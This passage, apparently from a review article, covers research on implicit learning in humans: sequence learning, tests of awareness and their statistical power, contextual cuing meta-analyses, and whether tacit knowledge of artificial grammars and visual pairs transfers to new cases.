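That comparison is weak because participants had different tasks in the two experiments. Halford's participants had to say what the interaction was. Remillard and Clark's only had to press a key slightly sooner, and the researchers averaged this gain over thousands of presses. An average gain of 5 milliseconds could mean that people had learned every context, or that they responded 20 milliseconds faster in a quarter of the contexts and had learned nothing about the rest.

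The awareness test was the part of the sequence experiments closest to Halford's question. It asked people what was likely to come next after a given run of positions. In the third experiment they could not answer it for any order, including the first, which involved only one previous position. Anyone who reads that the target goes from 1 to 3 more often than from 1 to 4 understands it immediately. Remillard and Clark's participants were sensitive to that fact but could not state it, so the number of variables did not cause their difficulty in this case.

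Halford's limit also applies to variables that a person must keep separate and relate to one another. Someone who has met a run of six positions many times might recognise it as a single item, much as people recognise a telephone number without relating its digits. They would then have a long list of runs, some slightly more familiar than others, and would never have to consider six variables together. One way to tell whether people had learned the interaction or only such a list would be to test them on contexts they had never met but could work out from the others. The sequence experiments do not include that test, because people practise all the contexts.

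Some evidence suggests that deliberate thought is of little use with material of this kind. Cleeremans and colleagues note that people who know in advance that there is a sequence learn a simple repeating one better than people who do not, but that this advantage disappears when the sequence is probabilistic. Looking for a rule helps only if the rule is easy enough to find, but the higher-order experiments show that people's responses can still pick up a weak trace of a harder one.

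### Predicting the next event without a rule

Cleeremans and McClelland showed how a simple mechanism could do this. Their model is a simple recurrent network, which the psychologist Jeffrey Elman had developed to study language. It receives one position at a time and predicts the next. Input units represent the current position, output units represent the predictions, and a layer of hidden units lies between them. After each step, the network copies the state of the hidden units to a set of context units. At the next step, the hidden units receive both the new position and this copy of their previous state.

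The 12-step sequence in the earlier table shows why the copy matters. When the light is at 4, the next position is 2 if it came from 3, but 3 if it came from 1. The input is the same in both cases, but the context units differ, so the network can learn to make a different prediction in each. As in the networks that Dienes tested on letter strings, the connections change a little after each error. Once the hidden state reflects two positions, its copy carries information about both into the next step, and the network can begin to use three. The number of positions it can use grows with practice, and nobody has to set that number in advance.

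The network's knowledge consists of the strengths of its connections, which affect every prediction at once. The network has no separate entry for any one context and never stores a statement such as "after 3-4 comes 2". Its knowledge can be observed only in its performance. Experimenters find the same pattern when people respond quickly to a sequence but can say little about it.

To compare the network with people, Cleeremans and McClelland assumed that people respond faster to a position the more strongly the network predicts it. Once they also allowed for the brief boost that a recent response gives to its own repetition, the model reproduced the main features of the data. It could also account for Cohen, Ivry and Keele's finding that counting tones prevents people from learning some sequences but not others. The steady relation between probability and speed in Remillard and Clark's data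 also fits this kind of mechanism, because a network's predictions vary in strength, whereas a rule either applies or does not.

The network fits other results less well. The speed gains of Remillard and Clark's participants levelled off after the second session, and Remillard reports that this often happens in experiments with six positions and two successors. A network that builds up its context bit by bit might be expected to improve for longer, as Cleeremans and McClelland's own participants did. The network also tends to lose information that it needs later but not in the meantime. If the first position determines the fifth and the three between them are the same either way, predicting those three doesn't train the network to keep track of the first. For the same reason, the network should have trouble learning regularities that skip over irrelevant positions, which Remillard's participants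 learned in 2008.

The model's success is also not evidence that people are unaware of what they learn. The model outputs response tendencies, and nothing in it corresponds to answering a question about the sequence. Cleeremans and McClelland's participants could name the back-and-forth patterns in the grammar, but a model of their speed alone would be the same if they could not.

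## Tests of awareness and the problem of weak null results, 1994–2026

Response times alone do not show whether people are aware of what they have learned, so experimenters have to ask them. By the early 1990s, participants had done badly on many awareness tests. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) set two requirements that a test must meet before failure on it can count as evidence of unconscious learning.

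The information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the same knowledge that improved the person's performance. McGeorge and Burton probably violated it by asking about the digit 3, since some people had been relying on repeated digits. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. A person might use a few vague but conscious memories to respond slightly faster over thousands of trials and still have nothing to say in an interview.

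Shanks and St. John applied both criteria to an experiment that Lewicki and colleagues published in 1987. In each run of seven trials, a target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen. Its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7, when people had to find it in a display of 36 digits. People got faster over 4,608 of these runs and slowed down when the experimenters moved the final target to the diagonally opposite quarter. None of them came close to stating a rule, but Lewicki's team counted people as aware only if they could give a complete set of four positions and the one that followed. The position on trial 6 was useful by itself, because after one of the quarters, the final target was twice as likely to appear in two of the quarters as in the other two. Someone who had noticed only this could have responded faster and still counted as unaware.

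The interview also lacked the screen, the keys and the pace of the trials, all of which might have helped people remember. Shanks and St. John recommended making the two tests as alike as possible and changing only the instructions. For example, people could be told to use everything they know, then see the same run of positions and press the key for where they expect the target to go.

Even a well-matched test usually comes after learning, so the experimenter has to infer what people were aware of earlier. But asking people during learning draws their attention to the pattern. When Baeyens and colleagues asked people about the relationships between stimuli during learning, the share of relationships that people seemed to be aware of rose from 18 to 77 per cent.

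Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by presenting material to people under general anaesthetic. Kihlstrom and colleagues played lists of related word pairs to patients about 67 times during surgery. The patients could not recall or recognise the pairs afterwards, but when they heard the first word of a pair and said whatever came to mind, they were more likely than usual to give the second. Cork and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different anaesthetic and found no effect. They excluded three patients who remembered the words, which suggests that some patients in studies like these were partly awake. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in anaesthetised patients or in any of the standard tasks.

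### Being right while guessing

To meet these requirements, experimenters generally use a forced-choice test, in which people must pick an answer even if they have no idea which is right. People who have learned something usually score above chance on it. Dienes and Berry argued that this does not make their knowledge conscious, and borrowed a distinction from research on words flashed too briefly to read. Knowledge is below the objective threshold if people score at chance when asked about it directly. It is below the subjective threshold if they score above chance but do not know that they know anything. Dienes and Berry thought being below the subjective threshold was closer to what most people mean by "unconscious".

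Researchers have used two criteria to decide whether knowledge is below the subjective threshold. Suppose someone judges 100 letter strings, says after each judgement whether it was a guess, and gets 65 right. If 24 of 40 supposed guesses are right, the knowledge behind them is unconscious by the guessing criterion, because 60 per cent is better than chance. The zero-correlation criterion is based on whether accuracy varies with confidence. This person got 41 of the other 60 strings right, or 68 per cent, and so was more accurate when more confident, which is a sign of some conscious knowledge. Someone equally accurate at every level of confidence would have no conscious knowledge by this criterion.

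A cautious person may say "guess" while having a fair idea of the answer. Asking people to bet money on each judgement does not reliably solve this, because those who dislike losing bet low even when they are fairly confident. Dienes and Anil Seth developed an alternative. After judging each string, people could bet either on their judgement or on a card they had picked from two they had just shuffled, one of which had a reward printed on the back. A wrong bet cost nothing, so anyone with the slightest confidence in the judgement should have bet on it. When people chose the card instead, about 60 per cent of their judgements were still right. They were more accurate when they bet on their own judgement, so the same people seemed to have both conscious and unconscious knowledge. However, some of them may have had a conscious hunch and wrongly thought it less likely to be right than the card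 was to win.

Confidence ratings and bets measure only awareness of judgement knowledge, not awareness of the structural knowledge behind it. Confidence can therefore correlate highly with accuracy even when a person's knowledge of the structure is tacit.

The dispute is partly about words, since one side calls knowledge conscious if a person can use it to choose correctly, and the other only if the person knows that he or she has it. Dienes and Berry tried to make the dispute more substantive by arguing that knowledge below the subjective threshold behaves differently from other knowledge. They expected it to transfer less well to related tasks and to be less disrupted by distraction.

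The most striking evidence for such a difference came from Hayes and Broadbent in 1988. People learned to manage a computer person that replied either to their latest move (the immediate version) or to the one before (the delayed version). The experimenters then changed a constant in the hidden equation. This hurt performance more in the delayed version, but when people also had to produce random letters or digits, it hurt performance more in the immediate version. A single learning system could hardly produce this reversal, and the argument does not depend on what people can report. But when Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993, the change had similar effects on both versions, with or without the second task.

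### Trying not to use what one has learned

People can normally choose whether to use what they consciously know. The memory researcher Larry Jacoby built the process dissociation procedure on this idea in 1991. People take a test twice, trying to use what they learned the first time (inclusion) and trying to avoid it the second time (exclusion). Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012), in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, give the equations, where *C* is the probability that a person controls the use of the knowledge and *A* is the probability that it influences the response automatically:

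inclusion = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A*

exclusion = (1 − *C*) × *A*

*C* is the rate at which someone produces learned items when trying to, minus the rate when trying not to. If those rates are 60 and 30 per cent, *C* is 0.30 and *A* is 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43.

Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans applied the procedure to sequence learning in 2001, comparing the two scores directly instead of using the equations. They trained 24 students, each on one of two 12-step sequences. Any given pair of positions was followed by a different position in one sequence than in the other. For half the students, the next target appeared a quarter of a second after each response. For the others it appeared at once, which was meant to leave no time for conscious anticipation. Both groups slowed down when the sequence changed. The students then pressed keys freely, first to produce a sequence like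 the training one and then to produce one that avoided its regularities.

The students who had trained with a pause could both produce the training sequence and avoid it when asked. Those who had trained without one produced pieces of it about as often when trying to avoid them as when trying to produce them. In the exclusion test, where they tried to avoid the training sequence, they produced an average of 37.7 three-step pieces of it and 31.6 of the other sequence. They also failed to tell old pieces from new ones in a recognition test. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans concluded that these students had learned the sequence unconsciously.

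The excess of trained pieces in the exclusion test is the most valuable part of this evidence because people were doing something they were trying not to do, whereas most studies infer unawareness from scores no better than chance. However, each group had only 12 students, and the difference between 37.7 and 31.6 was only just significant in a one-sided test.

Wilkinson and Shanks (2004) and Norman, Price and Duff (2006) trained people without a pause and did not find the excess. Their participants could also produce more of the sequence when they tried to than when they tried not to. If an effect as large as the original one existed, Wilkinson and Shanks had a probability of about 0.80 of detecting it (their statistical power), and Norman and colleagues had 0.75. Fu, Fu and Dienes (2007), in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness*, thought these figures unimpressive. But the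 probability that both studies would miss an effect of that size is 0.20 × 0.25, or one in 20. It would be higher if the real effect were smaller than first reported, as often happens with small studies.

Fu and colleagues noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had rewarded people for good performance in the test, while Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not. They trained 56 students without a pause, paid each of them 15 yuan for attending, and offered half of them another 50 yuan for doing well in the test. When trying to avoid the trained sequence, students without the offer still produced more of it than of the other sequence, as in Destrebecqz and Cleeremans's 2001 study, but students with the offer did not, as in Wilkinson and Shanks's 2004 study. Both groups had learned equally well, and both had some control over what they produced. In two further experiments, students produced more of the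 trained sequence when trying to avoid it despite the reward, once when a quarter of the training positions broke the sequence and once when training was short.

These results explain the conflict between the laboratories but leave the meaning of the original finding less clear. If money is enough to make people avoid the sequence, the unpaid students may have had conscious knowledge that they did not take the trouble to use. The procedure's equations exclude this possibility because they treat *C* as the same under both instructions. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2019), in *Assumptions of the Process-Dissociation Procedure Are Violated in Implicit Sequence Learning*, tested that assumption in three studies and found that it was wrong. Even after extensive practice, people did not use all their explicit knowledge when trying to avoid the sequence. Some of what looks automatic in an exclusion test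 is therefore likely to be conscious knowledge that people failed to apply. Barth wrote in a doctoral dissertation that this procedure had so far produced the most convincing evidence for two kinds of sequence knowledge, so the failed assumption seriously weakens the case for them.

Mong and colleagues avoided free generation by training 46 students on two sequences and asking them, in the exclusion test, to accept only fragments from one half of the session. Their estimates suggested that both controlled and automatic processes contributed. But a student who clearly remembered a fragment and forgot when it had appeared would make the same mistake as one who only found it familiar.

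### Searching for a T among Ls

The argument about sequence learning concerns a few experiments. Contextual cuing, which Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang introduced in 1998, allows a broader check because dozens of laboratories have used it with similar awareness tests. People search for a sideways T among Ls and press a key to show which way its stem points. Half of the displays repeat throughout the experiment, and the rest are new each time. People get faster at all of them but improve more on the repeated ones, so they must have learned something about where the T is in those arrangements.

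At the end of the experiment, people see the repeated displays mixed with new ones and say which they have seen before. In another version of the test, an extra L replaces the T and people guess where the T should be. They typically do no better than chance, and the experimenters conclude that the learning was unconscious.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 73 studies of this kind, with 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. People's scores did not differ significantly from chance in 78.5 per cent of the analyses. Taken together, though, the results suggest that some people had some awareness. If nobody had any, about 5 per cent of the analyses, or nine, should have been significant, but about 39 were. People also scored above chance, by any margin, in about two-thirds of the cases, when without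 awareness they should have done so in no more than half.

The researchers calculated the effect size *d*<sub>z</sub> for the 96 analyses with enough published detail. This is the average difference between, for example, correct and mistaken claims to have seen a display, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The average *d*<sub>z</sub> was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 62 per cent of people would have a positive difference, compared with 50 per cent if everybody was guessing.

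An effect of this size is easy to miss. The usual test statistic, *t*, is on average about *d*<sub>z</sub> times the square root of the number of people. With 16 people, the median in these studies, that is 0.31 × 4 = 1.24, but *t* has to reach 2.13 to be significant in a two-sided test. A study of 16 people therefore detects the awareness only when *t* is, by chance, well above its average.

| People tested | Typical *t* if *d*<sub>z</sub> is 0.31 | *t* needed for significance | Power |
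|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.24 | 2.13 | 21% |
| 36 | 1.86 | 2.03 | 44% |
| 84 | 2.84 | 1.99 | 80% |

The statistical power of a test with 16 participants almost exactly matches the 21.5 per cent of analyses that were significant. Together, the significant and non-significant results are about what one would expect if participants had a little awareness in all the experiments.

Another explanation is that participants had no awareness and journals preferred to publish significant results. In that case, the significant results should come mainly from small, noisy studies. Vadillo and colleagues found instead that studies with more test trials were more likely to detect awareness, and studies with more people seemed to be too. In one experiment by Smyth and Shanks, scores were not significantly above chance after 24 test trials but were after 96. The real average may still be somewhat lower than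 0.31, because researchers often omitted details of nonsignificant results.

When Vadillo and colleagues removed every significant result, the average effect size of the rest was still 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22). They took this as evidence against the possibility that people were fully conscious of the pattern in some experiments and fully unconscious of it in others. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because a test that misses awareness four times out of five would leave most of the "conscious" experiments among the nonsignificant results, where they would raise the average even if people were unconscious of the pattern in all the others. The effect sizes also varied more between studies than chance would explain, so awareness may well differ between versions of the task.

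Defenders of unconscious learning can point out that the learning effect is much larger than the awareness effect. The speed advantage for repeated displays usually has a *d*<sub>z</sub> above 1. Vadillo and colleagues answer that researchers measure speed over hundreds of trials but awareness with a few yes-or-no answers, often 24 in all. Most of the speed advantage also comes from a small number of displays. A person who recognises two of the 12 repeated displays for certain and guesses on all the others will, on average, say "seen before" to seven repeated displays (the two, plus half of the other ten) and to six of the 12 new ones. In a simulation, this difference of one display gave an effect size of only 0.44, and a little inattention would reduce it to the level in the real studies.

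The gap in effect size between awareness tests and search speed appears even where everyone agrees that the learning is conscious. When Brockmole and Henderson used photographs of natural scenes as the background, the effect size was 1.14 for people's guesses about the target's location and 6.54 for their speed advantage.

Few of the experimenters had set out to study awareness, which may explain why their tests were so short. The same problem occurs in research on probabilistic cuing, in which the target appears more often in one part of the display. *Unconscious or underpowered?* reports a meta-analysis of those experiments that found signs of awareness the individual studies were far too small to detect. Two new experiments with more sensitive measures also found signs of awareness.

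### Missing correlations and "unaware" participants

When people score above chance on an awareness test, researchers often argue that if conscious knowledge had produced the learning, people with more awareness would have learned more. If the two scores are not significantly correlated, they conclude that the learning was unconscious. In one contextual cuing experiment by Zellin and colleagues, awareness was marginally significant and its correlation with learning was 0.42, which was not significant. Vadillo and colleagues calculated that the data were compatible with any correlation between −0.14 and 0.77.

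Small samples are only part of the trouble. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, examined how reliable the scores are, meaning how far a person would get the same score if the measurement were repeated. Zoltan Dienes and David Shanks, who disagree about whether unconscious knowledge exists, were both among the authors. An unreliable score is mostly noise, and noise in either measure hides the relation between them:

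observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The researchers ran four experiments, each with at least 104 people. The learning scores had an average reliability of 0.45. They used the results of longer recognition tests to estimate that a test with the usual 24 trials would have a reliability of about 0.16. Even if learning and awareness were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would then average only about 0.27, the square root of 0.45 × 0.16. In a study of 16 people, a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant, which happens only about one time in six when the true value is 0.27. A non-significant correlation in such a study therefore gives almost no information about whether learning and awareness are related.

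They also combined their experiments with three by Colagiuri and Livesey, for a total of 1,383 people. The average correlation between the speed and recognition scores was 0.04, or 0.10 after correction for unreliability, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.23. If the two tests measured exactly the same knowledge, as the strictest sceptics hold, the corrected correlation should be close to 1. They also built a model in which one source of knowledge drives both scores. It predicted a correlation of about 0.30 for one of their experiments, but the observed correlation was no higher than 0.12 in any of the four. However, how much faster people get depends on more than what they know about the displays. Slow searchers, for example, have more time to save.

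A third argument relies only on participants who score at chance or below in the awareness test. If these "unaware" people still learn, it seems that their learning must be unconscious. Vadillo and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper why this is a mistake, using a simulation in which a single kind of knowledge, *s*, produces both scores. It has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across people, and each *e* is a separate random error with a standard deviation of 1:

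speed advantage in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*

awareness score = 0.3*s* + *e*

On average, people in the simulation have a speed advantage of 100 milliseconds and an awareness score of 0.3. About 39 per cent score zero or less on awareness, but their speed advantage still averages about 70 milliseconds, even though the model contains no unconscious knowledge. Most of these people knew something about the displays but scored low because the test was noisy. If they took it again, their average score would rise to about 0.2, an example of regression to the mean.

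The simulation shows only that a group chosen in this way would look unaware even if its members were aware, not that real participants were aware. The same applies when researchers select the displays that participants failed to recognise and then find that participants responded faster to them.

### Awareness that may not matter

Vadillo and colleagues concluded from the average of 0.31 that learning in these experiments was conscious. This follows only if people who recognise a display with better-than-chance accuracy are conscious of recognising it. For Dienes and Berry, it matters whether those people thought they were guessing, since unconscious knowledge could help them choose correctly. Sensitive tests are the most likely to pick up such knowledge, so a test sensitive enough to satisfy Shanks and St. John may measure some of the unconscious knowledge it was meant to exclude.

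People who have a little conscious knowledge of a pattern need not be faster because of it. A participant may remember two displays clearly and also respond faster to ten others that he or she doesn't remember. Fu and colleagues make a similar point in their paper on sequence learning, that evidence of some conscious knowledge does not rule out unconscious knowledge. This is a fair reply to the claim that all the learning was conscious, but it is not evidence that any of it was unconscious. Unconscious learning is also harder to demonstrate when participants have some conscious knowledge, because the experimenter can no longer point to a person with no awareness at all.

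A Bayes factor could establish that awareness is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect it. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if people have some awareness as if they have none, and a factor of one-tenth means the reverse. Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for their 96 effect sizes and found that most favoured no awareness. None favoured it strongly, though, and the typical lower limit was about 0.27, which means the data were nearly four times as likely without awareness. Several experiments strongly favoured awareness.

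The Bayes factor also depends on how much awareness the rival hypothesis predicts. The default setting that Vadillo and colleagues used gives even odds that the true effect is larger than about 0.7 in either direction. A *d*<sub>z</sub> near 0.3 can then fit the null hypothesis better than the rival one. In a study of 16 people, a test against a smaller, more realistic prediction would give less support to unawareness. Vadillo and colleagues recommend collecting awareness data until the Bayes factor rises above 10 or falls below one-tenth, which Bayesian methods allow.

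Some recent work questions whether people who report awareness have it. The preprint *Consciousness seeks simplicity* describes two experiments in which people learned artificial grammars from strings of letters, faces or body movements in virtual reality. For each new string, they judged whether it was grammatical and reported how aware they were of the basis for the judgement. People reported more awareness when a string contained repetitions, and the effects of repetitions on their judgements and accuracy could not fully explain the increase. The researchers argue that people cannot see the real basis of their decisions and so attribute them to the most noticeable feature of the string.

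If that is right, the scraps of conscious knowledge that participants often report may be explanations they made up afterwards, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. But repetitions are a real clue in many grammars, and people who notice one may be partly right about what guided them. The experiments show that reports of awareness can increase without a matching change in behavior, but not how much of the reported knowledge is false.

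Eye movements may reveal learning without requiring people to report it. In *Eye-movements Reveal Learning Inaccessible to Conscious Awareness*, Lavrova and Scolari (2026) had 65 adults compare words generated by artificial grammars, then gave them a surprise test of whether new words were grammatical. People looked longer at letters that broke the grammar and returned to them more often. They also looked longer at simple first-order violations than at second-order ones. In a second study, 44 people judged strings with the same structure in entirely new letters, and again looked longer at the violations.

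Lavrova and Scolari infer that this learning is largely inaccessible to awareness, partly because the accuracy of people's judgements did not significantly predict their eye movements. This is another missing correlation, and with 65 people it may reflect noise in both measures. They also found no difference between violations made with repeated letters and those made with different ones, and concluded from this null result that people were not relying only on repetitions. The longer looks are good evidence that people had learned something about the strings. To show that people were unaware of it, the researchers would need to ask about the letters they looked at for longer, with enough questions to detect an effect as small as the one in contextual cuing.

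## Whether tacit knowledge carries over to new cases, 2005–2025

A native English speaker who cannot explain what is wrong with "the red big box" will also reject "the green small tent", probably without having heard either phrase before. Tacit knowledge would be of little use if it did not extend to new cases. Earlier experiments with artificial grammars had found only limited transfer to new sets of letters. In 2005 John Williams, of the University of Cambridge, tested for transfer using material closer to a real language.

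### New articles for familiar nouns

Williams taught people four made-up articles to use in English sentences where "the" would normally go:

| | Living thing | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Near | gi | ro |
| Far | ul | ne |

*Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered* (Williams and Xue, 2024) describes how Williams tested whether people apply a hidden rule to new phrases. Williams told people which articles meant near and which meant far, but not that the choice of article also depended on whether the noun was a living thing. They heard 144 sentences containing phrases such as "gi dog" and "ne clock", then took a surprise test in which they completed new sentences by choosing between two articles. The nouns were familiar, but each had to be paired with an article it had not appeared with before. For example, someone who had heard only "ul bees", for bees far away, had to choose between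 "gi bees" and "ro bees" for bees nearby. Both articles mean near, so only the difference between living things and objects could guide the choice. In Williams's second experiment, people who could not state that difference afterwards chose correctly 64 per cent of the time.

Most attempts to repeat the result failed. Hama and Leow (*Learning Without Awareness Revisited*, 2010) had people choose among all four articles, which required getting both distinctions right, and the 34 unaware learners could not do it. Faretta-Stutenberg and Morgan-Short (*Learning without awareness reconsidered*, 2011) kept the choice between two articles, and their 21 unaware learners scored 54 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found 53 per cent among 36 unaware learners in 2021, and Kim and colleagues found 52 per cent among 33 in 2023. None of these scores was reliably better than guessing.

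But studies this small would usually miss a slight effect. On a test with 16 questions of this kind, people who guess will average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the true average were 53 per cent, a study of 30 people would get a significant result only about one time in four.

Researchers also differed in how they decided who was unaware. Rebuschat, Hamrick and colleagues suggested in *Triangulating measures of awareness* (2015) that this might explain some of the conflicting results. In their own version of the experiment, only four of the 14 people who trained in silence failed to report the rule, too few for a reliable average.

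Williams and Xue tried again with 90 students recruited online. They played each of the 48 training sentences once instead of three times, to keep people from spotting the rule, and added a picture to each. Afterwards they explained the rule, asked people whether they had been aware of it during the experiment, and counted anyone who reported even vague awareness as aware. Of these 35 people, 20 had mentioned nothing relevant until they heard the rule. This strict criterion reduces the bias from picking out unaware people with a noisy test, but does not remove it.

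The 54 remaining participants chose correctly on 60 per cent of the first eight questions that paired a familiar noun with a new article, and on 53 per cent of a second set. Their combined score of 56 per cent was reliably above chance but lower than in 2005, perhaps because they had less training or because more than half of the original participants were studying language-related subjects.

After each choice, people said whether it was a guess, an intuition or a memory. When they said they were guessing, they did no better than chance, even on combinations from the training sentences. They therefore showed no sign of knowing the rule unconsciously by the guessing criterion. In the first set of questions, they did better than chance when they had a feeling of being right or thought they remembered a phrase they had never heard.

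### Following a rule or matching remembered examples

Williams and Xue suspected that people were relying on resemblance to the training sentences. Someone who hears about bees near some wild flowers, for example, may think of a training sentence about "gi flies" and so choose "gi". To test this, they asked 33 other people how likely each of the first eight test items was to remind them of each training item that had the correct article. The unaware learners had tended to do better on items with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.78), and bees and monkeys came top on both measures.

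With only eight items, the data are compatible with any correlation from about 0.2 to 0.96. The raters also never compared the test items with training items that had the wrong article, so the ratings do not show that bees were more like the "gi" sentences than the "ro" ones. Williams and Xue present the result as a reason for further work. If it holds, the original experiment may not be evidence of unconscious knowledge of a rule, because someone who has only stored sentences and compares new ones with them has no rule in mind, conscious or unconscious.

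The same question arises about the most successful replication. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2011), in *Unconscious structural knowledge of form–meaning connections*, used rare Chinese characters as articles, and 40 students in Shanghai scored 56 per cent on familiar nouns with new articles. The researchers noticed that students could do this without any idea of living things. Most nouns in the training sentences had appeared with both the near and the far article for their kind, so students could have learned that nouns that take *chu* also take *guai*. (The materials that Williams and Xue reused rule out this shortcut, because each noun kept a single article in training.) Chen and colleagues therefore tested 30 more students on nouns that had not appeared in the training sentences, such as "whale" and "lamp". These students scored 58 per cent, and did equally well on answers they attributed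 to guessing or intuition.

A third group had to learn articles that depended on whether an animal was larger or smaller than a dog. This rule is easy to apply once stated, but the group scored 48 per cent on new nouns and 51 per cent on those from training. Chen and colleagues concluded that people implicitly learn the features that languages tend to mark, such as whether something is alive, but not arbitrary ones. If so, people can fail to pick up even a simple pattern without help.

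Another explanation is that people choose the article by how much a new animal or object resembles those in the training sentences. A whale is much more like the cow and the bear than like the sofa, so resemblance gives the right article. Resemblance is a less reliable guide to size, because the training sentences put the lion with the large animals and the cat with the small ones, and a tiger resembles both.

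A learner who generalises has extracted something that applies to any case with the relevant feature, while one who matches relies on stored examples, as Brooks proposed for letter strings. The two usually give the same answers, because new cases usually resemble old ones of the same kind. Telling them apart requires cases where resemblance and the rule lead to different answers. Suppose a person who has learned Williams's articles sees a toy dog on a nearby shelf. It looks like the animals in the training sentences but is not alive, so someone using the rule should call it "ro toy dog", while someone relying on resemblance should call it "gi toy dog".

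Cases that fit the rule but resemble nothing in the training sentences are equally useful. Every living thing in Williams's training sentences was an animal, so a person might have learned a rule about animals only. That person should choose "ro moss" for moss on a nearby wall, whereas someone who has learned about living things should choose "gi moss". Williams and Xue point out that the sentences also differed in setting, with animals mostly in natural settings and objects among man-made things. A person might have learned about the settings and ignored the nouns.

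The pattern of errors can also help show whether people apply a rule or match new cases to training items. Rule use should produce about the same accuracy on unusual cases as on typical ones, whereas with matching, accuracy should fall as the resemblance weakens. Williams and Xue suggest choosing test items in advance that resemble the training items very little, and seeing whether unaware learners still beat chance.

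### Sentences inside sentences

Living things and objects are familiar categories, but people might also pick up a structure that no single example displays, such as the way sentences nest. In "the dog who chased the cat barked", "barked" belongs with "dog", although a clause comes between them. Another clause could go inside that one, and so on without limit. Linguists call this recursion. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (2018) notes that people find sentences especially hard to understand when a clause is added in the middle, because it separates words that depend on each other. A finite-state grammar like Reber's cannot describe unlimited nesting of this kind, but a context-free grammar can, because its rules allow a phrase to contain another phrase of the same type.

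Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, tested whether people could learn such grammars implicitly. They made up nine syllables, including "wao", "piu" and "bam". Four acted as nouns, four as verbs and one as a word like "who", but nobody told the 161 participants, who were students in Beijing. The students listened to 168 sentences and counted the words in each. Half heard sentences from one of four recursive grammars, and the other half, the controls, heard sentences with scrambled word order. In the test, the students heard pairs of sentences of equal length and chose the one that sounded more familiar.

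The trained students did as well on sentence patterns they had never heard as on those from training, scoring about 59 to 69 per cent, against 51 to 55 per cent for the controls. Many of the wrong sentences broke the grammar in only one layer. An English equivalent would be "the dog who chased the cat the mouse", in which the clause about the cat is grammatical but the main sentence has no verb. When the error involved words on either side of an embedded clause, trained students chose correctly 65 per cent of the time and controls 53 per cent.

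The students had to treat "wao" and "piu" alike if both were nouns, although they had learned what went together only from the order of the syllables. This is harder to explain by matching whole sentences than Williams's result is. Memory for fragments could still explain it, because Rohrmeier and colleagues could not match the right and wrong sentences on how often their pairs and triples of words had occurred in training. They corrected for this statistically and concluded that the students had unconsciously learned relations between word classes as well as between individual words. Perruchet's objection to claims about rules, that some other regularity may remain, still applies.

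*Disentangling sequential from hierarchical learning in Artificial Grammar Learning* (2020) argues that counting could explain success with recursive grammars. This objection is strong for the simplest recursive grammars, which produce a number of words of one class followed by the same number of another. It is weaker for this experiment, because some of the wrong sentences swapped a noun and a verb, which leaves the count of each unchanged. The experiment could not show that people had learned recursion itself, because its sentences had at most three layers and a large enough finite-state grammar can produce any finite set of sentences. The test also used the same nine syllables as the training, so it does not show whether students could apply the grammar to new words.

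### Pairs of shapes and a night's sleep

In *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, Garber and Fiser (2025) replaced every item between the first and second phases of learning. They made pairs from 20 abstract black shapes, and the two shapes in a pair always appeared next to each other in the same arrangement. Each scene showed three pairs packed together on a three-by-three grid. Nothing marked the boundaries between pairs, so people could discover them only by noticing, over many scenes, which shapes stayed together.

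In the first phase, people watched 160 scenes made from six pairs of shapes, which were all horizontal for half of the people and all vertical for the rest. After a break, they watched 96 scenes made from eight new shapes, which formed two horizontal and two vertical pairs. People who had learned from the first phase that pairs are horizontal should find the new horizontal pairs easier to learn. In the test, people saw a real pair and a false one made from shapes of different pairs, and chose which was more familiar.

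At the end, people answered open questions about what they had noticed. Garber and Fiser classed anyone who mentioned recurring pairs or patterns as explicit and everyone else as implicit. They excluded the people, about one per cent, who mentioned that the pairs shared an orientation, so even the explicit learners had not reported the feature that was supposed to transfer. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices among the second-phase pairs, where guessing would give 50.

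| Break between phases | Learners | People | Same orientation as first phase | Other orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Explicit | 34 | 67.6 | 58.1 |
| 2 minutes | Implicit | 192 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| 12 hours, with sleep | Explicit | 21 | 66.7 | 51.2 |
| 12 hours, with sleep | Implicit | 140 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| 12 hours, awake | Explicit | 20 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| 12 hours, awake | Implicit | 150 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
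| 24 hours, with sleep | Explicit | 23 | 80.4 | 69.6 |
| 24 hours, with sleep | Implicit | 145 | 59.1 | 48.1 |

After a two-minute break, implicit learners had learned the new pairs with the other orientation but not those with the familiar one. Their earlier learning seemed to get in the way. Garber and Fiser found the same result when they repeated the experiment with diagonal pairs and 212 implicit learners. After a night's sleep, implicit learners instead did better with the familiar orientation, although they still could not report even the pairs. Twelve hours awake did not have this effect. The group with a 24-hour break slept but took the test in the evening, like the people who had stayed awake, so time of day cannot explain the difference.

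Garber and Fiser propose that before sleep, memories of horizontal pairs interfere with similar new ones, and that sleep turns orientation into a separate piece of knowledge that helps people pick out new pairs. Matching individual shapes cannot explain the transfer, because all the shapes were new. The transfer also does not seem to come from an analogy that people draw only when they meet the new material, since they should have been able to draw it after two minutes.

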